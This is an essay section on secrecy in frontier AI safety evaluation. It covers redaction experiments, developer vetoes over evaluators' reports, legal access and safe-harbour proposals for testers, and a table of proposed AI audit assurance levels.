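Experiments on secrecy have had mixed results, and none of those described here concerned AI. *Classified or Coverup* (Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues, 2021) reports an online experiment with about 2,500 people on the crash of TWA Flight 800, which some people blame on a US Navy missile. Two groups read the same government documents supporting the official explanation, a fuel-tank explosion. One group's copies had black boxes over blank spaces, so they looked redacted although no text was missing. A third group read old recipes.

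Of those who read the clean documents, 18% leaned towards the conspiracy theory, compared with 24% of those who read documents that looked redacted and 26% of those who read recipes instead. The apparent redactions cancelled most of the documents' effect, but did not leave readers more suspicious than the recipes did. In a second experiment, the researchers told readers that the redactions protected aviation safety and national security. This time the redacted documents did reduce belief in the conspiracy, though less than the clean ones. This is some encouragement for an evaluator who has to choose between publishing a redacted report and publishing nothing.

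Secrecy can make information more persuasive. *The Secrecy Heuristic* describes three experiments on American foreign policy in which people gave secret information more weight than public information and rated government documents as higher quality when they were secret. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) argues from two survey experiments that comments by unnamed officials can increase support for the use of force. In *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, however, respondents generally disliked secret negotiations, but minded them less when the government wanted to protect sensitive information than when it wanted to avoid criticism at home.

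Polls about AI show strong support for openness. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 adults, found that 89% would require companies to publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems. The same share wanted an independent review before release. Gallup found that 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems, while 48% wanted the government to test them and 37% wanted the companies to. But people who prefer openness in a survey may still trust a secret finding when an official cites it.

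People may believe a secret finding even when they shouldn't. Dudding's *Spinning Secrets* describes how, before the Iraq War, the Bush administration took much of its public evidence from a classified intelligence estimate. Colin Powell told the United Nations in 2003 that solid sources supported everything he said. The Intercept (2016) notes that the public learned months later, after the war had begun, that Powell's account of his sources differed from what they had actually said. Secrecy gave the claims authority while preventing outsiders from finding the errors.

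Officials now act on AI findings that the public cannot see, as the NSA did when it advised an immediate change of cryptography. Companies' own plans to switch early give that advice some indirect support, but there is no such support for the classified benchmark for AI models. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake.

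### Who learns what

Some invented numbers show what the public gains and loses when an evaluator accepts a veto. Suppose 20 models have a dangerous capability. Researchers who test only the public versions find it in 10 of them and publish every case. Evaluators with deeper access find it in 18, but developers block a share *b* of their reports. The public then hears about

18(1 − *b*)

models. Deeper access leaves the public better informed as long as developers block fewer than 44% of the reports. If they block half, the public hears about nine models, one fewer than from the researchers. The developers learn about all 18 in either case.

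Evaluators who accept limits on what they publish value private warnings as well as published ones, because a developer that learns of a danger can delay a release or add safeguards. Officials also have reason to value private briefings. According to a defence of secrecy in War on the Rocks, a site on foreign and defence policy, advisers are more likely to tell powerful people unwelcome truths in private. This is a good reason to keep a conversation confidential, but a weaker reason never to publish the test scores that prompted it.

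Academics who publish freely can answer that nobody outside knows *b*, because a blocked report usually leaves no trace. Their position also has drawbacks. Longpre and colleagues explain that researchers want to test the closed systems that millions of people use, but that rigorous work often requires access to internals, which those systems rarely provide. Some researchers also fear losing their accounts, so they may study a milder attack or share a result only with close contacts.

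Critics who fear capture would also point to findings that evaluators soften or never pursue because they want to be invited to the next test. A reader commented under METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR is open about this pressure, which makes the report easier to judge but does not remove the pressure.

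The table compares the four settings, using documented cases where they exist.

| | Government institutes | Contractors | Nonprofit evaluators | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block release | NIST: agency head or delegate. CAISI: White House officials, reportedly. AISI: not documented | US defence clause: the contracting officer | OpenAI, for results on non-public models | normally nobody; a sponsor can delay a paper |
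| Permitted grounds | NIST: not policy implications, if the work is fundamental research. CAISI halt: security, reportedly. AISI: no published list | the clause lists none | the published excerpts list none; METR has an informal understanding that OpenAI checks only for confidential material | for delay: the sponsor's confidential information, or a patent application |
| Typical access | non-public models, often with fewer safeguards | varies with the sponsor; RAND's 2024 study used two existing chatbots | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol: a version without safeguards, and the raw chain of thought | released models, under the company's terms of service |
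| What the public sees | AISI: scores for named models. CAISI: apparently no new evaluation since July 2026 | RAND: scores and method, without attack plans or model names | METR: its conclusions, without the material OpenAI considers confidential | usually the full paper |
| Remedy against refusal | NIST staff can appeal a formal refusal. Informal halt at CAISI: none known. AISI: not documented | none in the clause; the Defense Department hears appeals against its security review | none in the published excerpts; METR can retest the released model | none needed to publish; no assured appeal against a suspended account in 2024 |

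Greater access does not always mean less freedom to publish. University researchers have the most freedom and the least access, but AISI has deep access and still publishes a good deal, and contractors can face strict controls on publishing without any special access. No public record shows a contractor appealing a decision to withhold an AI evaluation, so it is unclear whether appeals work in practice.

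### A legal right of access

Evaluators would have less reason to please companies if access did not depend on an invitation. The EU's code of practice comes closest to providing such access. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues read it as requiring at least AL1. They think developers could already provide AL2 without significant security risks. The code binds only the companies that sign it, and it is unclear whether an evaluator could enforce it against a company that refused access.

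In a letter to US Senate leaders published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition points out that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow, and calls for mandatory, independent audits. OpenAI has also asked Congress for binding rules that include independent assessment, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

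Anthropic has drafted its own AI safety bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess companies periodically. Companies could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

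That duty would stop a company from using a confidentiality agreement to keep the most serious warnings from the government. But it would apply only to extreme risks, such as a biological weapon or cyberattack that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The warnings would also go to officials, not to the public.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres act as outside assessors for classified tests, while the agencies keep the final decision. The centres depend on their sponsoring agencies, not AI developers, for money, so they would be better able to catch a technical mistake than to resist political pressure.

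### Legal protection for independent testers

Researchers who test released models need protection more than special access. Longpre and colleagues found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. They propose that companies make two commitments to researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. A legal safe harbour would protect them from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension.

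Protecting researchers' accounts is difficult because a criminal can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let trusted universities or nonprofits decide whose accounts deserve protection, or at least give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. If an outside body made the decision, a company could not reserve protection for researchers it liked.

Security researchers already have some protection. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, according to CyberScoop. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, point out that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but had not done the same for AI safety research. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that connects businesses with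 independent testers, launched a standard promise that companies can adopt to authorise good-faith AI testing and give testers legal protection.

A promise of this kind helps only if the company that owns the model adopts it, and it doesn't help with tests that need an unreleased model or a version without safeguards. But it lets academics criticise a released model with less fear of losing access to it, and the company doesn't have to reveal any trade secrets.

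### Audit assurance levels

Miles Brundage founded the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) after leaving OpenAI. He and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an audit can establish and what its readers must still take on trust. Unlike Charnock and colleagues' access levels, AALs grade the audit as a whole, including how far the auditors rely on the company's word. The higher levels cover the whole company, since an audit limited to a public model could miss a more dangerous one that staff use internally.

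| Level | Length of the work | Example of a claim it could support | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | typically a few weeks | the auditors found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | months | the auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | problems in areas the auditors did not sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
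| AAL-3 | several years | the company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring | several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | continuous | the company kept to an agreed limit on computing power, even if it tried to cheat | entirely new methods of evasion; compromised hardware | several million dollars a year |

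Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 would be achievable by mid-2026 with enough investment, and that the two higher levels would be achievable in 2027 at the earliest. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

A stated level would help readers of a redacted report. If an audit was at AAL-1, they would know that the auditors largely took the company's word, however confident the conclusion sounds. But the levels grade what the auditors saw and don't cover how much they could publish. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. Readers would then depend heavily on the auditors' independence. To protect it, Brundage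 and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited. They also want standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.

They also suggest a response to refusals that would not need a new law. Financial auditors can count missing evidence against a company, and AI auditors could do the same when a developer denies them access without a good reason. Secrecy would then harm the company as well as its readers. The approach would work only if auditors could tell the public about the refusal, which METR's silent-exit terms did not allow.
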